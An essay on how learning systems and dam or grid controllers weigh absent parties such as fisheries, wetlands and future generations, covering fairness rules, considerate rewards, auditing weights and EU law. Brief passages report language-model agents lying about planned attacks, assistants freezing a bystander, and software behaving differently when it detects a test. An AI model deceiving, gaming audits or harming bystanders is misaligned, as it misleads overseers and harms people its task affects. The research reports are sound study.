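A learning system can maximise a social welfare function, such as one with Gini-type weights, instead of a plain sum. Because chance affects what each party gets, the designer must decide whether to average over the possible outcomes before or after applying the function. Suppose the function scores an outcome by its worst-off party, and the operator can choose any of the earlier policies, which gave two parties (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), or toss a coin between the first two.

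| Policy | Average first, then apply the rule | Apply the rule first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |

If W is the rule and V is what each party gets, the first method maximises W(E[V]) and the second maximises E[W(V)]. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way, but a rule that favours the worse off may not.

Averaging first makes sense if the operator tosses the coin every month, because over twenty years each party will get close to half. It makes much less sense if the operator tosses it once to decide which of two wetlands to drain, because one will be gone and the average of 5 will describe neither wetland. Uncertainty about the climate is more like the single toss, since people in 2100 will live through only one of the futures the designer simulated.

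*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) averages each person's outcomes before judging fairness. It trains one neural network to produce a set of policies, each fair by a Gini-type rule, so that users with different preferences can choose among them. It also proves that a policy that acts partly at random can be at least as fair as any fixed one, though only on average, as in the coin example.

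Their work also shows why a fair controller needs a memory. Suppose one district has already received 10 units of water and another none, and the operator can now give them (0, 10) or (5, 5). The rule puts a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off district and 0.2 on the other. If only the next delivery counts, the even split scores 5 and the uneven split scores 2. If the earlier delivery counts as well, the even split brings the totals to (15, 5) and scores 7, while the uneven split brings them to (10, 10) and scores 10.

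*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) shows how much a party can lose under a rule that ignores earlier rounds. Three parties each put one unit a round into a shared pool. Two of them want 2 units in each of three rounds, while the third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants 6. Each wants 6 units in total, but a rule that helps the worst-off party in each round separately gives the first two 4 units each and the third only 1. Zahedi and Freeman would give parties a prior claim on what they lent earlier, which would leave all three with 3 units each.

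Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats the parties alike can give lenders this priority, waste nothing and also ensure that nobody gains by misreporting their needs. Parties also need a share to lend before they can earn credit, so a wetland earns none unless the designer gives it a share and someone reports what it needs. If the designer gave the people of 2100 a yearly share from now on, by then they would have credit for decades of water that nobody could repay.

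In one of Siddique and colleagues' tests, a simulated manager looks after two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. The manager can introduce otters, control their numbers, fight poaching or do nothing. The reward is a list of the two population densities. The fair methods scored higher on the Gini-type measure than three standard algorithms. When the researchers tried weightings that had not come up in training, the fair methods also kept the two populations more balanced than the algorithm they were built on.

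The fairness therefore carried over to new preferences, but the ecosystem stayed the same and the controller always knew how many otters and abalone there were. A real operator may go years without a count. Researchers could simulate this by freezing the abalone count that the controller receives while disease reduces the actual population. If the controller had learned to keep a safety margin, more abalone would survive.

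### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves behind

A designer who can't say what later people will want may still be able to reward software for leaving them able to pursue it. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give a learning agent its ordinary reward until it finishes, then add a payment that depends on the state it leaves:

final reward = α₁r + γα₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here r is the agent's own reward for its last step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is one possible measure of how well others could do from that state, and P(V) is the probability that it is the right one. The designer sets the weights α₁ and α₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients.

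In a variant of this method, two agents share a small grid at the same time, and the first receives a fraction α₂ of the second's reward at every step. Both need to make a box in a factory that has only one key. The first agent learns, while the second follows fixed rules.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
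| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest coefficients, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning it loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so the first agent returns it when the coefficient is above 1/90. When the coefficient is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first agent to the second without raising the total.

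A small weight can therefore do a lot of good when other parties' needs can be met with little sacrifice. If a dam operator could protect spawning fish by moving one release by a week, while losing almost no power, almost any positive weight on the fish would be enough.

The reward can also follow different rules. In another example, several agents wanted to play with the same doll. An agent rewarded for the others' average prospects left the doll close to most of them, while one rewarded for the worst-off agent's prospects left it closer to the furthest agent. An agent that lost reward only for making others worse off didn't move it. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds Gini-type weights to these options. It also describes a reward based on which tasks others could still begin. At a dam, the software could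 earn more reward for leaving the reservoirs in a state that still let people fish, irrigate and supply a town. This requires a list of possible activities, but no forecast of which ones people will prefer.

Realistic measures of how others would fare are hard to find. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but have not tried to solve the problem. Nobody can observe or survey the people of 2100, and if the set of measures leaves out the fishery, raising α₂ won't make the agent protect it. An agent that expects a bad final reward may also learn never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if every step carries a penalty and rewards are not discounted, but running a dam has no natural end, so the designer would have to give the rewards at intervals.

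### A bystander with no weight

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a person whom the reward leaves out. In simulations on a five-by-five grid of walls and boxes, an assistant learned to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment, which is how much a person's next three moves affect what happens. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

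| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the spot the bystander was trying to reach. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box blocking the way in place because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when trained to serve the user's goal, possibly because the bystander's movements got in the way.

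A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The omission theorem concerns an optimiser that reaches the top score while parties compete for a resource, but on these grids the assistant could sometimes help the user without getting in anyone's way.

The researchers then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user also achieved less. Giving both people equal weight in the reward therefore did not guarantee a better result for the bystander.

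Empowerment would be a poor measure for many absent parties. A wetland or a person not yet born cannot act, so either would score zero whatever the assistant did. Counting the tasks that later users could still begin avoids this problem, and researchers could test it on the same grids. They would train a considerate agent on a list of guessed tasks for later users, then introduce users with tasks not on the list and count how many of those tasks they could complete.

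### Learning weights from people's judgements

Designers can also infer weights from what people think is right. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year doing this with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that takes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that can use it. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often for convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

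The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Participants compared pairs of possible deliveries that differed in distance, local poverty, the time since the recipient's last donation and other factors. A program then looked for the weights that best explained each person's answers:

score = β₁ × distance + β₂ × poverty rate + …

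Participants could also set the weights themselves, and each chose the model that represented their views better. For every new donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With ten candidates, first place earns nine points, second place eight, and so on down to zero. Staff see the resulting list with an explanation of the recommendations.

When Lee and colleagues tried the system on past donations, it shared food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. They also warn that the way people build their models may influence the views those models capture. Answering forty comparisons may produce different weights from setting them directly.

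The people who eat the food didn't take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know little about how the food reaches them, and that the charity didn't have their contact details, for privacy reasons. Employees of the recipient organisations represented them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and only 15 completed all the individual sessions. One recipient was an animal shelter, whose employee came only to the first session.

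Even so, the participants had more influence than usual. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the main design decisions. On the Nile, this would be like asking farmers to weigh power against irrigation after someone else had left out the floodplain.

Past donations are also a fairly easy test, because they come from the same charity in the same city. If fuel prices doubled, participants might care more about distance, but their models would keep voting with the old weights. Researchers could check the method by finding some of the missing clients, asking them to rank the same deliveries, and comparing their answers with the models' votes, then repeating the exercise after food prices had risen. If the models represented the clients badly even though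 employees knew them personally, there would be little reason to trust similar models for people in 2100.

### Learning a rule from how people react

A system can also learn how to share a resource from how people respond. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, using a game with four players and a pool of 200 units. Each round, a planner divides units from the pool among the players, who decide how much to give back and keep the rest. Whatever they give back grows by 40 per cent, but the pool cannot exceed 200. If the planner hands out the whole pool, players must return about 71 per cent (1 ÷ 1.4) to refill it.

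Simple rules failed in opposite ways. Under equal shares, players could take without giving back, and only 5 per cent of pools lasted all 40 rounds. Shares in proportion to each player's last contribution kept 60 per cent of pools going, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who gave nothing back in one round received nothing in the next, and so had nothing to give from then on.

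Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained a planner by trial and error on these virtual players. Its reward was the total that all the players kept over the game. With real people, 65 per cent of pools lasted to the end, more than half of them with all four players. The players kept about 150 per cent more than under proportional shares, and inequality was lower, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.2 compared with almost 0.4.

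The planner typically shut out people who gave nothing back for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. The researchers turned this second habit into a simple rule:

w = (R ÷ 200)²²

Here R is the size of the pool and w is the fraction of it that the rule divides equally. The rest goes to players in proportion to their contributions. When the pool is full, the rule divides all of it equally, but at 95 per cent full it divides only about a third equally, and at 90 per cent a tenth.

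In a second experiment, this rule earned the players about as much as the planner did and shared it more equally. A retrained planner later earned them more than the simple rule did but shared it less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. Some of this preference may come from the researchers having explained how the rule worked, since they told the planner's groups only that the planner aimed to make all players as much money as possible.

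The planner also succeeded with new people. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row, and their earnings rose from the first to the third under the planner but fell under proportional shares. But all the participants came from the UK or the US, and the game changed little between experiments.

In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) changed the setting much more, though only in simulation. They put 50 individuals in a network, each sharing a pool with their neighbours. Individuals tended to copy neighbours who were doing better. The planner's reward was the average level of resources. The planner learned over runs of 200 steps on four types of network, and in one type almost everyone ended up cooperating.

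The researchers then generated new networks and ran them for 20,000 steps. On two of the four types, the planner did well at first, but cooperation later fell and inequality rose. A simpler rule extracted from the planner's behaviour worked on all four. In some conditions, this rule lets poorly connected individuals keep more of what their own pool produces. It mainly rewards contributions among those with a middling number of connections, and it shares more equally around the best connected when resources are plentiful. An even simpler rule that ignored connections did well only where everyone had the same number of them. A dam operator might also do better to study a trained controller and write down a rule based on what it does than to run the controller in conditions it wasn't trained on.

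Both planners had a practical reason to look after the people in the game, because the pool and the planner's reward shrank if too many stopped contributing. An irrigation planner lacks this reason to look after a fishery, because the fishery has no contribution to withhold from the irrigation budget. To see whether this matters, researchers could add to Koster and colleagues' game a fifth party that receives units but never gives any back. They would include its receipts in the planner's reward during training, then slow the growth of the pool and see whether the planner still gives the fifth party a share.

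### Language models that share a commons

A language model comes with weights that it picked up in general training, and the operator may not know what they are. One way to find out is to give several models a resource to manage. Piatti and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that talking to each other helped the models to avoid overusing it, as Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) recount in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*

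Bhandary and colleagues built a harsher game. Each agent builds up industry and weapons, can attack its neighbours, and draws on a shared biosphere. If it runs out, everybody loses. The researchers also misled the agents by saying that green energy restores the biosphere, when it only slows the damage.

Agents depleted the biosphere less when they knew how much of it was left and had a record of whether their neighbours kept their word. Letting agents see their neighbours' resources led to more attacks but also left more of the biosphere intact. Some agents lied about whom they planned to attack, even without permission to lie.

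This suggests that measuring a silent party's condition and reporting it can help protect that party. But the agents also had a selfish reason to protect the biosphere, because they could not survive without it. A better test would add a wetland whose loss would not harm the agents. Researchers could then show its condition to half the groups and see whether those groups left more of it intact.

### Exchange rates between lives

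Researchers can also look for a model's weights by asking it to choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. They then fitted a curve for each group of people:

U = a ln(N) + b

N is the number of people saved, and a and b come from the model's choices. If two groups both have an a of 1 and one group's b is 0.7 higher, saving one person in that group counts for about as much as saving two in the other (e^0.7 ≈ 2).

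By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Forced choices may exaggerate such differences. A model that treats two lives as equal still has to pick one, and a slight but consistent lean towards one answer can look like a strong preference.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change the weights. They had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles based on US census data, and trained a small open model to give the assembly's answers. The trained model also moved towards the assembly's views on questions it had not been trained on.

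That is some evidence that the new weights can carry over, at least to similar questions. But every member of the assembly was an imaginary living American, so it did not represent a Sudanese farmer or a person born in 2100. Even a model trained on a better assembly might not act on the answers it gives. A researcher could test this by asking the model to trade water for people today against water for people in 2126, then having it run a simulated reservoir for a century without mentioning the later residents to it. If its releases implied a much lower weight for those residents than its answers did, the training would have changed its answers without protecting their water supply.

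## Who can inspect the weights and overturn them?

An operator can publish a high weight for a fishery while running software that releases water as if the weight were much lower. Someone has to find the difference and get the weight changed.

### Working backwards from decisions

Ordinary optimisation finds the best decision for a given set of weights, while inverse optimisation works backwards from decisions to the weights that would have made them best.

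Suppose an operator divides each month's water between farms and a fishery. An auditor estimates that another million cubic metres is worth 100 − x points of welfare to the farms if they already have x million, and 60 − y points to the fishery if it already has y million. If the operator maximises the farms' welfare plus w times the fishery's, the last unit of water must count for the same in either place:

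100 − x = w × (60 − y)

Otherwise, moving a little water from one to the other would have improved the result. The implied weight is therefore w = (100 − x) ÷ (60 − y).

| Month | Water available (million m³) | Farms | Fishery | Value of one more unit to farms / fishery | Implied weight of the fishery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 130 | 90 | 40 | 10 / 20 | 0.5 |
| May | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 / 40 | 0.5 |
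| June | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 / 60 | At most 1 |
| July | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 / 50 | 0.2 |

In April and May, a point of welfare for the fishery counted half as much as a point for the farms. The auditor can infer less from June, when any weight up to 1 would have left the fishery with nothing. July had as much water as May, but the fishery got only half as much as it had in May. Either somebody changed the weight, or the operator was responding to something the auditor's model leaves out, such as a heatwave. The auditor therefore knows to ask about July.

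Real decisions rarely fit a single weight exactly. The auditor can then look for the weight that makes the decisions look least mistaken:

minimise, over w, the sum of (best possible score − score of the actual decision)

Both scores use the same w. The auditor has to fix one party's weight in advance, because if every weight were zero, all decisions would score the same and look perfect.

An operator's choice from a menu of policies reveals only a range for how much they value an outcome. In the earlier example of three dam policies, moving from A to B cost 125,000 dollars a year for each extra percentage point of fish, and moving from B to C cost 1.5 million. An operator who chose B must have valued a percentage point between those amounts.

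The main weakness of the method is that it can't separate a low weight from a low estimate of the benefit. If a second auditor thinks extra water is worth only half as much to the fishery as the first does, the releases in April and May imply a weight of 1. The auditors would then disagree about whether the operator had treated the fishery equally, even though they agree about every release. More data on releases wouldn't settle this, so they would need evidence about how much extra water benefits the fishery.

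Auditors should draw up their own list of parties, because if they copy the operator's list, they will also miss anyone the operator left out. Nobody can calculate a weight for the wetland without first asking what water does for it.

### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor who can run the software in a simulator can raise what one party stands to lose, keep everything else the same and see how the release changes, so they don't have to rely on past decisions.

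In the example, with 100 million cubic metres available and a weight of 0.5, the fishery's share should rise from 20 million to 30 million if each unit of water became twice as valuable to it, and to 36 million if each unit became three times as valuable. A controller that always leaves the fishery 20 million isn't weighing its interests, though it may be obeying a minimum flow. Repeating the test in a dry month would help show whether it is, because a minimum flow would still hold when water was scarce.

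The same approach can reveal a discount rate. Suppose the controller would give up 100 units of power to prevent a fish kill next year, but only 55 to prevent an identical one twenty years later. The implied rate is about 3 per cent a year. If it would give up nothing to prevent one a year after that, the designer has probably set an end date.

Researchers used a similar approach to estimate a language model's exchange rates between lives. An auditor can also rename the fishery, or make other changes that shouldn't matter, and check that its share stays the same.

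Software can also behave differently when it detects a test. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that cut their emissions only under laboratory conditions. Auditors should mix altered cases with ordinary ones and compare the results with what the operator actually released.

### Rival framings

These tests use the problem as the designer defined it. In *Rival Framings* (2017), Quinn and colleagues tested the definition itself, using the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. They kept the same broad goals (hydropower, water for farming and flood protection for Hanoi) but changed how the objectives measured them, then searched for the best policies under each version.

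Policies that minimised expected flood damage turned out to increase the risk of catastrophic floods, to the benefit of hydropower. An invented example shows how minimising an average can allow this. One policy causes damage of 10 in one year out of ten, and another causes 1,000 in one year out of 2,000. The average damage is 1 a year under the first and 0.5 under the second, so an optimiser that minimises the average chooses the second.

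Quinn and colleagues found that worst-case objectives were too unstable to represent the trade-offs well. The worst result in a thousand simulated years depends on a single year, so a new set of simulations can change which policy looks best.

An auditor can apply this method by rerunning the search with several reasonable versions of the objectives and comparing each party's results. If the fishery gets 20 million cubic metres under one version and 5 million under another, the choice of version matters more to the fishery than a modest change in its published weight. The operator should then have to explain that choice. But the auditor has to think of the alternative versions, and can overlook the same things the designer did.

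### What the record should hold

An audit is much easier if the operator has recorded each choice that affects the weights. The table shows what part of such a record might look like for the Nile benchmark.

| What to record | Entry for the Nile benchmark |
|---|---|
| Parties counted | Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt |
| Affected parties left out | Upstream countries, ecosystems, Sudanese farmers who rely on the annual flood |
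| End date | December 2044, with no value for water left in the reservoirs |
| Discount factor | The value used, the length of a step and the equivalent yearly rate |
| Limits | The run stops early if a reservoir runs dry or overflows |
| Changes | Two objectives for unusually bad months dropped from the original model |

The record should also include the weights and the maximums used to rescale the rewards, since either can change a party's influence. Whenever someone changes a weight or maximum, the record should include their name and reason. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a drop like the one in July can't tell whether somebody intended it.

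European law will soon require something similar for AI systems classed as high-risk. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lists the technical documents providers must prepare. These must cover "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters and any important changes over its lifetime. The list doesn't mention an end date or a discount rate, though a strict regulator could treat both as parameters. It includes the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, but that wording is a poor fit for others the system might affect, such as a wetland or a person born in 2100.

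### Rigging the values

A perfect record of the weights doesn't show whether somebody rigged the process that produced them. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people could rig this process in an AI system that is supposed to follow society's combined values. Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes those combined values in a way that gives the manipulator a result they prefer.

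Baum sorts manipulations by the three choices every designer must make, and by whether they happen during the system's design or its use. The last column of the table applies the design examples to a dam.

| Choice | Baum's example in design | Baum's example in use | Possible version at a dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals | Leave the fishery out of the objectives |
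| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals | Ask people what they would pay to save "a swamp" |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None | Merge a district that is short of water with four that have plenty |

A designer can also manipulate the result without doing anything that looks wrong. Several discount rates, end dates and fairness rules are reasonable, so a designer could try them all and keep the ones that favour their client. Baum describes this as choosing "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". Inspecting the chosen rule wouldn't expose this, but comparing its result with those from rival framings would show how much the client gained from the choice, and a record of earlier runs would show what else the designer had tried.

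Past violence can bias the result too. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations for their own sake, and that they would be a much larger share of the world's population if not for genocide. A system that learns from everyone alive today may therefore give absent parties less weight than it would have otherwise. Nobody can calculate the size of this effect, partly because imported diseases also killed many people, but it undermines the idea that a survey of living people is a neutral starting point.

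Stand-ins for absent parties can lie about what those parties want. A representative of the fishery might exaggerate its needs because they expect the farmers to do the same. Baum also points out that if AI systems gained standing themselves, somebody could mass-produce copies with the same values. An operator who lets software speak for absent parties should therefore fix the number of votes each party gets, however many copies of its stand-in are running.

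Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include the campaign for women's suffrage and the teaching of ethics, so manipulating society's values isn't always bad. Baum suggests judging a manipulation by whether the existing process approves of it, whether it improves decisions about standing, measurement or aggregation, or whether some independent ethical theory supports it. Such a standard can't come from the combined values, because people would already have manipulated them.

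Baum's evidence comes mostly from politics, since AI systems that combine society's values are still rare and mainly used in research. The warning about designers seems the most relevant to dams and grids today, because a consultant can use existing technology to adjust a model towards a preferred answer.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, because a failure could endanger people's lives and health on a large scale (Recital 55).

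However, most software that allocates water or power may fall outside this category. The July 2026 amendments (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) define a safety component as one that exists to prevent risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software used solely to optimise performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a review of the draft official guidance by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway".

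Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classify AI that senses pressure in a drinking-water system as high-risk, along with AI that spots anomalies to support decisions about distributing load or shutting down parts of a grid. They classify AI that forecasts electricity demand or grid imbalances as not high-risk. The Commission accepts that errors in forecasting imbalances could affect grid stability, but it excludes those systems because it sees no direct link to harm.

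Software that chooses which homes lose power in a shortage seems closer to the high-risk examples. A program that plans a dam's water releases is harder to classify. It would probably count as high-risk if a fault could flood a town, but a provider might describe a program that only divides water between farms and turbines as performance optimisation.

The test also misses the problem that matters most for absent parties. A controller that dries out a wetland because the wetland's weight is zero hasn't malfunctioned. Even if it had, the loss of wild fish would count under the definition only if it harmed people or property.

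### Two rights that stop at infrastructure

When a water or power system counts as high-risk, two of the Act's most useful protections don't apply. *Article 27*, in the European Commission's edition, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them and how people can complain. This requirement doesn't cover safety components in critical infrastructure.

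*Article 86*, from the same edition, gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. It has the same exclusion. Someone refused a loan with the help of such a system can ask what part the AI played, but a farmer who loses irrigation water can't do so under this article, though another law may give them that right. The July 2026 amendments left both exclusions in place.

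*Article 49* of the EU AI Act requires providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses to register them in an EU database. Infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. The technical documents go to regulators, and national bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from those regulators if they need them for their work. A commissioner for future generations could do so only if that office also enforces the relevant EU law.

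Any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national regulator, as the law firm Steptoe explains. An environmental group could do this if an operator failed to document what its software optimises. It couldn't complain under the Act merely because the software gave the fishery too little weight, since the Act doesn't require operators to give it any.

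These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Older systems are covered only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private dam company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged.

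### Who can go to court

People who can't get help from an AI regulator may still be able to use constitutional or environmental law. In a 2021 working paper, Araújo and Koessler found that 81 of 196 national constitutions mention future generations, but only about 32 of those impose a duty towards them. Even a clear duty achieves little unless someone has legal standing to enforce it. In the German climate case, for example, the court upheld only the claims of living people.

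In 1990, a group of children asked a Philippine court to cancel the country's timber licences, on behalf of themselves and generations not yet born. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed them to sue for those future generations, reasoning that each generation is responsible to the next for preserving nature. The ruling let the case continue but didn't cancel any licences. Since 2010, court rules have let any Filipino citizen sue to enforce environmental law on behalf of others, including people not yet born.

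Those rules also helped animals in a 2015 case about oil exploration in the Tañon Strait, a protected stretch of sea. Two people sued in the name of the whales, dolphins and porpoises living there. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether animals can sue, because the two people could bring the case themselves as stewards of nature. It declared the exploration contract void.

Justice Marvic Leonen warned in a separate opinion that a judgment could bind future people who never chose the person claiming to represent them. This objection is serious because if a careless representative loses a case about a dam, the court may refuse to hear the same claim again when the people it concerned are alive to make it. Courts could reduce this risk by treating such a defeat as final only for the people who brought the case.

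### What a court can order

American courts normally require a plaintiff who has suffered harm or soon will, but harm to a living person's interest in fish can count. Conservation groups, supported by the state of Oregon, used the Endangered Species Act to challenge the federal plan for running eight dams on the Columbia and lower Snake rivers. In 2017, a judge ordered the operators to send more water over the spillways in spring instead of through the turbines, so that more young salmon would reach the sea alive. The judge gave the operators until 2018 to prepare, and an appeals court upheld the order.

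The judge required the operators to spill as much water as state limits on dissolved gas allowed, without calculating how many kilowatt-hours a salmon is worth. Those limits exist because too much gas in the water can harm fish. Courts will probably find it easier to impose a limit than a weight. Anyone with a flow gauge can check whether a river has fallen below 30 million cubic metres a month, but checking a weight requires the model, the data and agreement about the benefits.

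If a court found a dam's software unlawful, it could order the operator to return to an earlier policy, or to block any release below a minimum flow while engineers retrained the controller. It could also require a new search that includes the missing floodplain. That last remedy resembles the German court's order to parliament, since it makes the operator reconsider without dictating the result. It may achieve little on its own, because the operator could give the floodplain a tiny weight and end up with the same releases.

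A court also has to act before the loss is permanent, so a temporary limit early in the case may do more good than a perfect judgment ten years later.

### Letting later people judge

People in 2060 can't take part in today's decision, so some proposals would let them judge it afterwards. Their review could correct the weights and teach later designers something, but the people who chose the weights may have retired or died by then, so the threat of a bad report probably won't influence their choice much.

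The review would have more force if money depended on its outcome. American coal companies must provide a financial guarantee before they start mining, and they get it back once they have restored the land. A dam operator could similarly deposit 10 million dollars, which would grow to about 24 million in thirty years at 3 per cent interest. Reviewers would return the money if the wetland was healthy and otherwise spend it on restoration.

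The reviewers might want to keep the money, so both sides would need to agree in advance how to measure the wetland's health. The deposit also covers only losses that money can repair, and an operator who causes a loss bigger than the deposit may just forfeit it.

Expiry dates for the weights could prompt a review sooner. The United States licenses non-federal hydropower dams for at most 50 years, and regulators can set new minimum flows when a licence comes up for renewal. But if the renewal is late, the operator gets yearly licences on the old terms, so an operator who likes those terms loses little by delaying.

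Weights that expire need a better default. The software could switch to a cautious policy, such as a higher minimum flow, until people agree on new weights. This would give the operator a reason to negotiate quickly, but it would weaken the farmers' position. Those with orchards that take years to bear fruit might stop investing if they risk losing water at every renewal. A guaranteed minimum supply during negotiations would reduce that risk.

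The time between reviews should also be shorter than the time it takes to do permanent damage. If a wetland can't recover from eight dry years, reviewing the weights every four years leaves time to respond, but every ten years is too late. Frequent reviews also carry a risk for absent parties, because each one gives living people another chance to lower the absent parties' weights. One safeguard is to require a public vote to reduce an absent party's weight but not to raise it.

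Reversible defaults work best when people don't know what later generations will want. If two policies are about equally good, the operator should choose the one that later people can undo, such as keeping the floodplain instead of building on it. This rule is good for breaking ties but can't settle every choice, because waiting can also cause permanent losses.

Of the three, expiry dates with a cautious default seem the most useful for ordinary weights, because they take effect while the people responsible are still around. Reversible defaults matter more for decisions that could destroy something permanently. A review decades later mainly helps people learn, unless somebody has set money aside.

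### Operators' objections

An audit examines the rule, not each decision, so grid operators don't need to wait for an auditor when a large power station fails. Frequent retraining is harder to deal with. If engineers update a controller every week, a yearly audit covers a version that is no longer in use. Operators could run the stake and delay tests automatically on each new version before it takes control, and call in an auditor if any party's result changes by more than an agreed amount.

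Operators also worry about security. A full model of a power grid could show an attacker which lines to damage, and this may be one reason the EU keeps infrastructure systems out of its central database. But the operator could publish the discount rate, the end date and the list of parties without revealing the grid's weak points, and let approved auditors inspect the full model in a secure facility.

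If irrigation companies knew exactly how the software responded to reported shortages, they could exaggerate their own. The operator could publish those details later or check the reports against satellite images of the fields. Secrecy is also risky because, as Baum warns, hackers or dishonest staff can change the weights too. Keeping a copy of the record outside the operator's control would make such changes easier to detect.

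Cost is the other common objection, and lawmakers have accepted part of it. The European Parliament and Council justified the 2026 amendments partly by pointing out that late technical standards and slow preparations in member countries had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also simplified the paperwork for smaller companies.

Much of an audit takes little work by comparison. Engineers already have to enter an end date and a discount factor, so recording them takes almost no extra work. Each run of the Nile benchmark took 48 hours, so testing ten rival framings once each would take twenty days on one machine, or two days on ten.

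Measuring what happens to absent parties is the expensive part, since someone has to count fish and survey wetlands every year. A small dam whose effects are easy to reverse may not justify a full monitoring programme, and neighbouring operators could share one. An operator that controls enough water to destroy a fishery has a much weaker excuse for not monitoring.
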